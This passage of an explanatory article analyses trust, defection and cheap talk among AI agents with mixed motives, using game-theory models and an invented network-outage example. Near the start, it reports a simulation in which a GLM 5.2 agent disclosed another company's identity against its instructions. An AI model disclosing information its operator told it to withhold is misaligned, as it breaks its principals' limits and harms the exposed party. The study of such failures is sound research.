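# Trust and defection among AI agents with mixed motives under uncertainty

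## Basic terms: mixed motives, defection and trust

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for its owner by taking actions, such as sending messages, running commands or making payments. When agents of different owners deal with each other, their interests usually agree in part and conflict in part. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting. Suppose two internet providers, Northnet and Southnet, connect their networks, and a Northnet customer cannot reach a website that Southnet hosts. The fault could lie in either network, and each provider's agent holds logs that the other needs to find it. If both share their logs honestly, they find the fault in minutes and both owners gain. But the logs also show who an owner's customers are, how much spare capacity it has and whether the outage was its own mistake, which the owner would rather keep private. Either agent can withhold its logs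 or send a doctored version, and the other cannot see what it intends to do.

Northnet and Southnet are invented, but Pereira, Sherry and Thaker (2026) simulated a similar case in *Instantiating the Knowledge Plane*. They gave each organisation on a small virtual network its own agent, which controlled one machine and could message its neighbours. In one run, a website failed because another company's requests had overloaded its server. When Claude Opus 4.7 powered the agents, the site owner's agent reported the overload but withheld the responsible company's name, as instructed. GLM 5.2 mistook the same traffic for an attack and revealed the company's identity, against its instructions. Pereira and colleagues leave open what happens when networks that distrust each other withhold data strategically or lie.

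In game theory, withholding the logs is defection, which means choosing an action that protects or enriches oneself but worsens the joint result. An agent can defect for two quite different reasons, and small games with explicit payoffs distinguish them.

### Three games

In the first two games, two agents each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate (share honest logs) or defect (withhold or falsify their logs). The numbers are one agent's earnings, and the same table applies to its partner.

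| Outcome for the agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 4 |
| It defects, the partner cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the partner defects | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models in such games. If Southnet's agent cooperates, Northnet's agent scores 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Southnet's agent defects, Northnet's agent scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores one point more in either case, so two agents that each maximise their own score both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each agent does best by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

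The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a less valuable hare alone. Defecting earns 3 whatever the partner does, while cooperating earns 4 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise. An agent cooperates if it is sure its partner will, and defects if it expects the partner to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, meaning that neither agent gains by switching alone, but both agents earn less under mutual defection.

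*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed and fear as differences between payoffs, so a program needs no feelings to act on them. Greed is the payoff from defecting alone minus the payoff from mutual cooperation. Fear is the payoff from mutual defection minus the payoff from cooperating alone. In the assurance game greed is −1 and fear is 3, so fear is the only reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma both are 1, and removing fear would not solve the problem, because an agent certain of its partner's cooperation would still gain a point by defecting. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) classifies games by the same two motives and calls those with only greed Chicken. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts a game as a social dilemma if it has either motive, which includes the assurance game; the narrower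 sense given above excludes it.

Which remedies can work depends on the motive for defecting. In the assurance game, changing what the agents believe is enough, because good evidence that Southnet's agent will share gives Northnet's agent a reason to share. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither such evidence nor talk helps. Tewolde and colleagues leave non-binding messages, or "cheap talk", out of their list of working mechanisms because defecting remains the better choice whatever the agents tell each other first. A remedy there has to change the payoffs or attach later consequences to the choice, for example through more rounds with the same partner, a record that future partners can read, or an enforceable contract. These remedies can also help in the assurance game, though they may be more burdensome than necessary. In practice, choosing a remedy is difficult because a single defection looks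 the same from outside whether greed or fear caused it.

The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of *n* agents holds some coins and either puts them into a common pot or keeps them. The rules multiply the pot by a factor *f* and split the result evenly among all the agents, including those that gave nothing:

payoff = (*f* × coins in the pot) / *n* + coins kept

A coin in the pot therefore adds *f* coins to the group's earnings but returns only *f*/*n* to the agent that gave it. If *f* is between 1 and *n*, every contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off, which makes the game a social dilemma. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with two agents and four coins each. With *f* = 1.5, each agent earns 6 if both contribute and 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, it ends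 with 3 and the other with 7.

Orzan and colleagues also use factors outside that range. At 0.5 the pot shrinks, and two contributors end with 2 coins each when they could have kept 4. At 3.5 even a selfish agent does best by contributing. It earns 14 coins rather than 11 if the partner contributes, and 7 rather than 4 if the partner does not. The same two actions can therefore be part of a contest, a dilemma or a joint project, depending on the factor, which the agents may not know.

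### Four kinds of uncertainty

In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three kinds of imperfect information that can lead to conflict. They write about states and wars, but their definitions also apply fairly well to software.

Mistrust is uncertainty about what a partner wants or is able to do. Northnet's agent does not know whether Southnet wants the fault found or would prefer to hide its own mistake, or whether Southnet's agent can retrieve the right logs. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a player is either "normal", with the preferences of an assurance game, or "bad", with those of a prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent cannot see which. A normal player's fear thus comes from the possibility that its opponent is bad.

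Misperception is seeing a partner's action wrongly. For example, Southnet's agent sends complete logs, but the transfer cuts the file short and Northnet's agent thinks some were withheld. Execution noise is a related problem in which an agent does something other than what it intended, as when Southnet's agent means to send the logs but attaches the wrong file. Northnet's agent then sees correctly what happened but may still misjudge why.

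A misunderstanding concerns what the partner has seen, or how far it trusts you. Southnet's agent does not know that its file arrived incomplete, so when Northnet's agent stops sharing, Southnet's agent cannot tell whether this is retaliation or plain hostility. A delivery report visible to both sides would remove this problem, because each agent would know what the other had read. Misperception would still be possible, since the report could be wrong.

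The fourth kind, payoff uncertainty, means not knowing how far the agents' interests are aligned in a given game. Northnet's agent may be unable to tell whether pooling logs will cut repair costs for both providers or mainly give Southnet a list of customers to poach. This differs from mistrust because Northnet's agent could know Southnet's goals fully and still be unsure. Orzan and colleagues model payoff uncertainty by adding random error to the multiplication factor that each agent observes. The error has a standard deviation of 2, so an agent can easily observe 3.5, or zero, when the true factor is 1.5.

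### Trust, reputation and commitment

The most useful definition of trust here is an agent's estimate of the probability that a partner will cooperate. This is close to the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, which *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) describes as the best accepted: the subjective probability that another will perform an action on which one's welfare depends. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) narrows it to the probability that the other keeps a promise. Acemoglu and Wolitzky instead use the word for the belief that the opponent is of the normal type. An agent's confidence in a partner's type can differ from its confidence that the partner will cooperate. Northnet's agent might be 90% sure that Southnet's means well but only 60% sure that it will share, since a well-meaning agent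 may also defect out of fear.

Whether 60% trust is enough to justify cooperating depends on the game. The confidence threshold is the lowest probability of a partner's cooperation at which cooperating is worth the risk. In the assurance game above, it is 75%, because a 75% chance of 4 is worth as much as a certain 3. The trust deficit is the amount by which trust falls short of the threshold, here 15 percentage points. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because defecting is the better choice even with complete trust.

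Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches agents who did not deal with it. If Northnet's agent remembers that Southnet's agent once sent a doctored log, that memory gives Southnet's agent a reputation only if a third network hears about it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likens reputation to collateral, because an agent can lose it by behaving badly. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that owners can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no stable reputation to lose, in which case its promises are cheap talk.

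A commitment is an arrangement that restricts an agent's later choices or penalizes it for breaking a promise, and that others can verify. Suppose the two providers sign an enforceable contract under which any agent that defects must give its partner 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting now earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the partner does, so neither agent gains by defecting. This result depends on the contract being enforceable. The power to make commitments can also cause harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists threats, extortion and mistaken commitments that nobody can undo among its dangers.

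### Two kinds of artificial agent

Most of the experimental evidence on AI agents comes from two kinds of program. One is the reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error. In a common variant called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate, for every situation and action, of the total reward that will follow. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move a small step towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agents of Leibo and colleagues learn this way, with a neural network to store the estimates. Each treats the other learner as part of its surroundings and does not reason about what the other is learning. This kind of learning is enough to produce defection from "fear". In the assurance game, if the partner still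 acts at random, cooperating earns 2 on average and defecting earns 3, so the agent's estimate for defecting becomes the higher one. The partner's estimates move the same way.

A language model is a program that writes by predicting how a passage continues. When used as an agent, it receives a description of its situation and replies with a decision. Tewolde and colleagues state the rules and payoffs in plain words, instruct the model to maximise its own points, and label the actions A0 and A1 so that the names don't reveal the game. The model may reason in writing before it gives a percentage for each action, and the experimenters' software draws the move using those percentages. In repeated games, the next prompt includes a record of recent rounds. In one sample reply, Gemini 3 Flash identified the game as the prisoner's dilemma despite the neutral labels. It wrote its expected payoff as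 2*q* + 1 − *p*, where *p* and *q* are its own and the partner's probabilities of cooperating, stated that it controlled only *p*, and set *p* to zero. Unlike the learner, such a model does not change its internal settings during play. It adapts by reading the record, so its choices depend on its earlier training and the exact instructions as well as on the payoffs.

### Measuring cooperation

Experimenters usually summarise a group's behaviour in a single number, a cooperation index, which can vary widely between set-ups. The index is commonly either the share of cooperative moves, which Orzan and colleagues report, or the share of the possible joint gains that the group obtained. Tewolde and colleagues use the second form, rescaling payoffs so that 0 stands for everyone defecting and 1 for everyone cooperating.

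The two forms agree in the prisoner's dilemma above, but in the assurance game one can rise while the other falls. Two defectors earn a total of 6 points, two cooperators earn 8, and a cooperator and a defector earn 3. Half the moves in the mixed pair are cooperative, but its share of the joint gains is −150%.

The forms also diverge when agents are willing to cooperate but do it badly. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group and instructed them to maximise the group's revenue. Each copy held information that others needed, and sharing it carried no penalty. Copies of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 94.6% of requests truthfully, but the group completed only 50.4% of the tasks that perfect play would have achieved. GPT-4.1-mini, from the same year, answered 77% of requests and reached 5.8%. It submitted only 11%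 of the tasks for which it already held all the information, so much of its shortfall was not due to withholding.

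## Theory: how doubt about a partner's intentions leads to defection

### The confidence threshold

Two agents that both prefer mutual cooperation will still defect if each one's trust is below the confidence threshold, which is 3/4 in the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. Greed and fear give the threshold for any game of this shape. In this one, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting if the partner cooperates and 3 points less if the partner defects. The gain and the loss balance when trust equals

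confidence threshold = fear / (fear − greed)

or 3 / (3 + 1) here. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold at 3/4, so higher stakes alone do not raise it. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 4 to 6 lowers it to 1/2, and so does giving the lone cooperator 2 points instead of none.

How far Northnet's agent trusts Southnet's agent depends partly on how far it thinks Southnet's agent trusts it, because Southnet's agent has a threshold of its own. Southnet's agent has to make the same guess about Northnet's, so each agent is guessing about the other's guesses, and so on without end. Game theorists avoid this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour.

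### A partner that may be bad

Acemoglu and Wolitzky study how doubt about a partner's intentions leads to defection in the security dilemma, a standard model of how mutual fear leads to war. A normal player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If it defects against a cooperator, it earns *g*, the first-strike gain, which is less than 1. If it cooperates with a defector, it loses *l*. A bad player always defects. Each player is bad with probability *b*, independently of the other, and neither can see the other's type.

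Suppose that normal players cooperate. A normal player then meets a cooperator with probability 1 − *b*. Cooperating earns it (1 − *b*) − *bl* on average, and defecting earns (1 − *b*)*g*. Cooperation is the better choice if

(1 − *b*) − *bl* ≥ (1 − *b*)*g*, or equivalently *b* ≤ (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

Applying this to the assurance game requires subtracting 3 from every payoff so that mutual defection earns 0. Mutual cooperation then earns 1, defecting alone earns 0 and cooperating alone earns −3. So *g* is 0, *l* is 3, and peace is possible only if at most 1/4 of players are bad. This is the same confidence threshold as before, because when 1/4 of players are bad, the chance of meeting a cooperator is 3/4.

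Above the cutoff, the only equilibrium is universal defection. If 30% of players are bad, both players are normal in 49% of meetings, but they still defect. Below the cutoff, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a normal player will still defect if it expects other normal players to. To cooperate, normal players therefore need both evidence that bad players are rare and some reason to expect other normal players to cooperate. A first-strike gain makes cooperation harder by lowering the cutoff, from 25% to 14% when *g* is 0.5 and *l* is still 3.

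Letting one player move first removes much of this problem. A second player that sees cooperation knows that the first player is normal, and cooperates in return. If the second player never misreads the move and fewer than 25% of players are bad, a normal first player always cooperates, and universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. But if the second player mistakes cooperation for defection 5% of the time, the cutoff falls from 25% to 21%. With 20% bad players, a normal second player that thinks it has seen a defection concludes that its partner is bad with 83% probability, so it defects. In repeated play, one misread move can affect many later ones.

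### How fear spreads

A 1% chance of meeting a bad partner can be enough to destroy cooperation, even though it is far below the 25% cutoff. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that this can happen if the other agents differ in how readily they defect and cannot see each other's readiness.

In their game, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons, which is the defecting move. Building costs a country *c*, an amount that only it knows. A country that builds alone gains an advantage worth *μ*, and one that fails to build while the other does loses *d*. If neither builds, both get 0. If *p* is the chance that the partner defects, defecting is the better choice when

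*c* ≤ (1 − *p*)*μ* + *pd*

A country with costs below *μ* defects even if it is sure that its partner will cooperate. Other countries prefer to cooperate if their partner will, but those with costs only slightly above *μ* will defect if they have even a little doubt.

Suppose *μ* = 1, *d* = 200, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One agent in a hundred has a cost below 1 and always defects. Every other agent can work this out, so each knows that its partner will defect with a probability of at least 1%. By the formula, defecting is then better for any agent with a cost below 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. About 3% of agents now defect, which makes defecting better for agents with somewhat higher costs too.

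| Round of reasoning | Least chance that the partner defects | Agents that therefore defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | costs below 1 |
| 2 | 1% | costs below 3.0 |
| 3 | 3% | costs below 7.0 |
| 4 | 7% | costs below 14.8 |
| 5 | 15% | costs below 30.5 |
| 6 | 31% | costs below 61.7 |
| 7 | 62% | all |

Universal defection is the only equilibrium. Agents pay 50 on average for weapons that give nobody an advantage, even though in 98% of meetings neither agent is the kind that would defect whatever the other did.

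Suspicion spreads less easily if the same 1% of agents have costs below 1 but the other 99% have costs between 50 and 100. The risk of meeting one of the 1% still makes defecting worthwhile at any cost below 2.99, but no agent has a cost between 1 and 2.99, so the reasoning stops there and the other 99% can cooperate. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, since even a cost of 100 is less than the loss of 200, but it is no longer the only one.

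Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition separates the two cases. Write *F*(*c*) for the share of agents with costs of at most *c*. Fear spreads to everyone, however small *μ* is, if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

The left side is what an agent with cost *c* expects to lose by cooperating if everyone with a lower cost defects. If this loss is at least *c* at every cost, defection by each group gives agents with slightly higher costs a reason to defect too. In the even spread, *F*(*c*) × *d* is 2*c*, so the condition holds at every cost. In the population with the gap, it fails at a cost of 3, where the left side is only 2. If the condition fails anywhere, some cooperation is possible as long as *μ* is small enough.

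Agents that cooperate whatever they expect others to do also stop defection from spreading. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) allows costs higher than *d*, so that some agents would rather suffer an attack than arm. If costs in the example ranged evenly from 0 to 400, half the agents would have this preference. In the only equilibrium, agents with costs below 1.99 would then defect. They make up 0.5% of all agents, twice the share that always defects.

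So the number of bad agents matters less here than the number of slightly nervous ones. If everyone knows just one agent's cost, and it is at least 2.99, that agent and 99% of its possible partners can cooperate, even in the population where fear would otherwise lead every agent to defect. Universal defection also requires the agents to reason, or learn, their way through the whole chain. If they all stopped after the third round in the table, only 7% would defect.

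### Noisy knowledge of the payoffs

In the arms race each agent's cost is independent of the other's. Agents may instead face the same payoffs but each estimate them with a small error, as when Northnet's and Southnet's agents estimate how much pooling their logs will save. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) analysed this kind of payoff uncertainty, and *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through the earlier paper's leading example, in which two players decide whether to invest. Not investing earns 0. Investing earns *θ* if the partner also invests and *θ* − 1 if it doesn't. Subtracting 3 from the assurance game's payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and dividing by 4 gives this game with *θ* = 1/4.

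If both players know *θ* and it lies between 0 and 1, mutual investment and mutual refusal are both equilibria. Suppose instead that each player gets a reading of *θ* with its own small random error. A player whose reading is below 0 refuses, whatever it expects its partner to do. A player whose reading is exactly 0 thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner's reading is below 0, so it expects its partner to refuse at least half the time. It would lose at least half a point on average by investing, so it also refuses, as do players with slightly higher readings.

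The cutoff keeps climbing in this way. At readings above 1, investing is best whatever the partner does, and applying the same argument downwards from there produces a second cutoff that keeps falling. The two cutoffs meet at 1/2. A player with that reading thinks its partner is equally likely to invest or not, and expects zero gain from investing.

In the assurance game at *θ* = 1/4, small errors in the players' readings of *θ* remove the cooperative equilibrium that exists when they know *θ* exactly. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a player invests only when its reading is at least 0.25 too high, which happens 0.6% of the time. Smaller errors make investment even rarer.

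The rule behind this is risk dominance, which the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more against a partner equally likely to choose either one. Against such a partner in the assurance game, cooperating earns 2 on average and defecting earns 3, so defection is risk-dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson proved for two-player, two-action games that vanishingly small errors force players to choose the risk-dominant action. Risk dominance can also favour cooperation. If defecting earned 1 instead of 3, the confidence threshold would be 1/4, *θ* would be 3/4, and small errors would rule out mutual defection instead. The same is true of any symmetric assurance game with a threshold below 1/2.

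Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, studied a harsher variant in which no reading makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. Their players are unsure whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A high reading is evidence for the assurance game, and a high enough one proves it. Even so, if mutual defection is risk-dominant in the assurance game, no player ever cooperates.

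The reason lies in what each player believes about the other's beliefs. With a confidence threshold of 3/4, a player cooperates only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner's reading doesn't prove a prisoner's dilemma. It must also be at least 75% sure that its partner is at least 75% sure of the same thing about it, and so on without end. Each further layer requires a reading that is *e*/2 higher, where *e* is the largest possible difference between the two players' readings. A reading of 10*e* is enough for the first 22 layers but not for the 23rd. A player with that reading therefore defects, even though it is certain that the game is an assurance game and that its partner is certain of this too.

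Real agents are unlikely to compute 23 layers of belief. Acharya and Ramsay offer the layers as a metaphor for political leaders' suspicions, and they leave open how often real situations meet their assumptions. Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the predicted outcome in such games without reasoning this deeply. In their symmetric games, treating the partner's choice as a coin toss leads to the same action, and a cautious or poorly informed agent might well do that. The coin-toss rule also implies that agents can cooperate when the threshold is below 1/2. When Acharya and Ramsay lowered the threshold to 1/3 in one of their games, they found an equilibrium in which players with high enough readings cooperate.

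### When doubt sustains cooperation

All these models start from a game in which certainty would allow cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, by contrast, certainty rules out cooperation. Both agents defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to reward or punish them. In the round before, they know that both will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so they defect in that round too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however long the game is.

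In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) assume that one player in this game thinks its partner is probably an ordinary selfish player, but has a small probability *δ* of being able to play only tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. This small doubt is enough to produce cooperation for most of a long game.

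For example, Northnet's and Southnet's agents have 1,000 rounds left in a prisoner's dilemma. Each round, an agent gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Relative to mutual defection, mutual cooperation earns 1, defecting alone earns 2 and cooperating alone loses 1. Northnet's agent thinks there is a 1% chance that Southnet's agent plays tit-for-tat, but Southnet's agent is actually selfish.

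If Southnet's agent defects right after Northnet's has cooperated, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, since a tit-for-tat agent would never defect at that point. The backward argument then applies, so both agents defect for the rest of the game, and Southnet's agent earns at most 2 points from that moment on.

As long as the doubt remains, Northnet's agent can cooperate until its partner first defects. This strategy earns 1,000 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 point if it doesn't, so on average it earns at least 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9 points. The agent's equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much on average.

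Southnet's agent can share in this by imitating tit-for-tat. An agent that copies its partner's moves ends up within 3 points of the partner's total, because it is exploited in at most one more round than its partner is. By Kreps and colleagues' argument, which assumes the worst case at each step, imitation guarantees Southnet's agent about 4 points, compared with the 2 it could get by defecting. So it imitates, and Northnet's agent learns nothing about its partner's true type until late in the game.

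In their notation, *a* is the payoff from defecting alone and *b* the payoff from cooperating alone, here 2 and −1. Neither player defects while more than

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*δ*) / *δ*

rounds remain, provided that the players are in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. With a 1% doubt this comes to 803 rounds. It does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the two agents cooperate for at least the first 9,197. In other equilibria defection can come earlier, but the total number of rounds that contain one still has a ceiling that doesn't grow with the game.

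The bound is of little use for short games. In a game of 100 rounds, it guarantees nothing unless the doubt exceeds about 8%. Kreps and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. For one set of payoffs, it allows defection in the last ten rounds against a partner certain to play tit-for-tat, even though defection would occur only in the last round.

The doubt can also be about what the other agent knows. Even if both agents know that Southnet's agent is selfish, Southnet's agent still has a reason to imitate a cooperative one if it isn't sure that Northnet's agent knows. Northnet's agent then gains by acting as if it doesn't.

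### What decides which way doubt cuts

A 1% chance of an unusual partner ruins cooperation in the arms race but sustains it in the repeated game. Much of the difference comes from how the unusual partner behaves. In the arms race, it always defects whatever others do, so cooperating with it is harmful and others can only protect themselves. In the repeated game, it plays tit-for-tat, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, which gives selfish agents a reason to act as if they were tit-for-tat agents too.

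Doubt about whether a partner plays tit-for-tat changes nothing in a single prisoner's dilemma, because passing for a tit-for-tat player takes repeated rounds. The kind of doubt also matters. Kreps and colleagues tried a version in which the unusual partner enjoys mutual cooperation instead of following tit-for-tat, so its payoffs are those of an assurance game. If only one player has this doubt about the other, both defect throughout. If both have it, either long cooperation or constant defection is possible. This suggests that a reputation for reciprocating is more useful to AI agents than a reputation for being nice, at least when the number of rounds is known.

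Fear of defection reinforces itself only in games where one agent's defection makes defecting more attractive to the other. In Chicken, an agent wants to defect only if its partner will give way, so the thought that the partner may defect is a reason for restraint. Secrecy keeps the peace for a related reason in an example from Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 paper, where a large country doesn't know whether a small one has acquired dangerous weapons. The large country may be greedy, in which case it attacks if it thinks the small one is probably unarmed, or fearful, in which case it attacks if it thinks the small one is probably armed.

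Suppose that a greedy opponent attacks when the chance that a small country has weapons is below 30%, and a fearful one attacks when it is above 60%. If the country keeps this chance at 40% and reveals nothing, it is safe from both. Compulsory inspections would reveal whether it has weapons, which would leave it open to attack by the greedy opponent if it is unarmed or by the fearful one if it is armed. More transparency between agents therefore doesn't always make them safer, although it usually should in the assurance game, where fear is the only motive for defecting.

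### What costless talk can do

The agents could try to reduce this doubt by telling each other what they intend. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give two tests for whether to believe such a message when nothing enforces it. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to do what it announced once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true.

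In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible. An agent that expects its partner to believe the promise still earns more by defecting, and it wants its partner to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself.

The same message is credible in the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0. A speaker that expects to be believed does best by cooperating, and a speaker that plans to defect gains nothing by lying, because it earns 3 whatever its partner does. But this depends on a defector not benefiting from its partner's cooperation. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann used a game in which two cooperators earn 9 each, two defectors earn 7 each, and a lone defector earns 8 while its partner gets nothing. Mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a defector earns a point more if its partner cooperates, so an agent that intends to defect would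 also promise to cooperate. Aumann concluded that the promise carries no information and should not change what the agents do.

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but doubt his conclusion, and suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring about cooperation. Aumann showed that a promise in such a game need not be informative, but not that it never is. Farrell had argued in an earlier paper that the order of decisions matters. If the speaker chooses its move before its words, Aumann's objection is compelling. If it speaks first, it may reason that its partner will probably believe it, which makes keeping the promise its best move. Charness (2000) notes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that both views are internally consistent. In his laboratory experiment, when the message came before the move, pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time.

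Baliga and Sjöström showed that talk can be informative even though every agent wants its partner to cooperate. In their 2004 model, agents say either "Dove" or "Hawk" before they act. In the informative equilibrium, the most peaceful and the most aggressive agents say Dove, and those in between say Hawk. Having peaceful agents say Dove and aggressive ones Hawk would not be an equilibrium, because aggressive agents would do better by posing as doves. If both agents say Hawk, both cooperate. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both defect. If both say Dove, agents with high costs cooperate and those with the lowest costs defect.

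For the population with costs from 0 to 100, their equations give dividing lines at 7.2 and 18.5. The table shows three agents' average payoffs from each way of talking and acting. An agent that says Dove and hears Hawk defects in every case.

| Agent's cost of defecting | Says Hawk | Says Dove, then defects | Says Dove, cooperates if it hears Dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.7 | **−2.2** | −14.7 |
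| 12 | **−10.6** | −11.2 | −15.7 |
| 50 | −44.3 | −49.2 | **−20.0** |

The agent with a cost of 3 will defect anyway, and says Dove so that its partner might cooperate and be exploited. The agent with a cost of 50 says Dove because it wants peace, and accepts some risk to get it. The agent with a cost between these mostly wants to match its partner's move, so it says Hawk, which makes that move predictable. An agent that always defects would never say Hawk, so two agents that both say it can trust each other.

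Fear can no longer spread among the agents that say Dove, because the middle group doesn't say it. A partner that says Dove has an 8% chance of defecting, which is enough to make defecting worthwhile at costs below about 17. But no agent that says Dove has a cost between 7.2 and 18.5, so the risk is too small to make those above this range defect. The messages have created the same kind of gap in costs that stopped the contagion earlier.

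Nobody in this population cooperates without talk, but with it both agents cooperate in about 68% of meetings. In another 12%, an agent with a low cost exploits one with a high cost. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no amount of talk can remove this risk entirely, because the agents that always defect will not identify themselves. The gain also depends on such agents being rare. Mutual cooperation rises to about 95% if they make up 0.02% of the population, but no equilibrium of this form exists if they make up 4%. There is also always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages and defects.

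The construction relies on agents having private costs, which give them different reasons to speak. Acharya and Ramsay found that talk helps little when the doubt concerns payoffs that both agents share. In two of their games, letting one player send any of a finite number of messages changes nothing. Letting both players choose between two messages doesn't help either, if a player loses little by defecting against a cooperator. They have no general result, and they assume, as in Aumann's game, that a defector prefers a cooperating partner. In one example without that assumption, talk makes cooperation possible.

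Public statements by outsiders can make defection more likely. Baliga and Sjöström's 2011 paper adds an extremist from country A who wants A to fight, knows how aggressive A's leader is, and can only make public statements. The extremist makes a hostile statement when A's leader would otherwise cooperate but is nervous enough to be pushed into defecting. The statement makes country B more likely to defect, and A's leader expects this and defects too. Silence is harmful too, because it suggests to B that A's leader may need no encouragement to defect. Both countries know what the extremist wants and would be better off without these messages, but neither can safely ignore them if it expects the other to react.

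## Theory: what misread actions do to repeated cooperation

Agents that connect the same two networks will deal with each other many times, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents in a prisoner's dilemma. This works only if they don't know which round is the last, because otherwise they can reason backward from that round and conclude that they should defect in every round.

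*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses the most common payoffs for this game. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner gets nothing. If Southnet's agent plays tit-for-tat, Northnet's agent can gain 2 points by defecting now, but its partner will defect in the next round. If Northnet's agent then goes back to cooperating, it earns 0 in that round instead of 3, and this loss outweighs the gain if the chance of another round is above 2/3. If it keeps defecting, it loses 2 points in every later round, which outweighs the gain if that chance is above 1/2. So when the chance of another round is above 2/3, neither of two tit-for-tat players has a reason to defect.

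### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Now add execution noise. The moves in one round determine what tit-for-tat prescribes for the next, which gives a process with four states.

| This round | Next round without an error | Next round with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both cooperate | One defects |
| Only Northnet's agent defects | Only Southnet's agent defects | Both cooperate or both defect |
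| Only Southnet's agent defects | Only Northnet's agent defects | Both cooperate or both defect |
| Both defect | Both defect | One cooperates |

If Southnet's agent sends the wrong file once, Northnet's agent retaliates in the next round, while Southnet's agent copies its partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to start mutual defection as to restore mutual cooperation.

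In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each state, so each agent cooperates half the time and earns (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round. Two agents tossing coins would do equally well. Every move is a copy of an earlier move, each copy has the same small chance of error, and eventually nothing remains of the original cooperation. If *ε* is the error rate, the probability that an agent cooperates in round *n* is

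1/2 + (1 − 2*ε*)ⁿ / 2

The error rate affects only how quickly cooperation decays. At a 1% error rate, the probability of cooperation falls to 75% after about 34 rounds, and at 0.1% this takes about 346 rounds. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. Over ten rounds at a 1% error rate, the damage is slight, and each agent still cooperates with 91% probability in the tenth.

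Misperception affects repeated cooperation in the same way as execution noise. An agent that mistakes a cooperative move for a defection will retaliate, and its partner sees a defection it did nothing to provoke.

### Forgiveness and its price

Molander's remedy is to forgive some defections unconditionally. An agent playing generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and also cooperates after a fraction *q* of defections. To find how large *q* can safely be, write *T* for the lone defector's payoff, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for the lone cooperator's payoff. A partner that defects once gains *T* − *R* immediately and loses *R* − *S* in the next round with probability 1 − *q*. A partner that always defects earns *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P* per round, compared with *R* for cooperating. Neither beats steady cooperation as long as *q* is no larger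 than the smaller of

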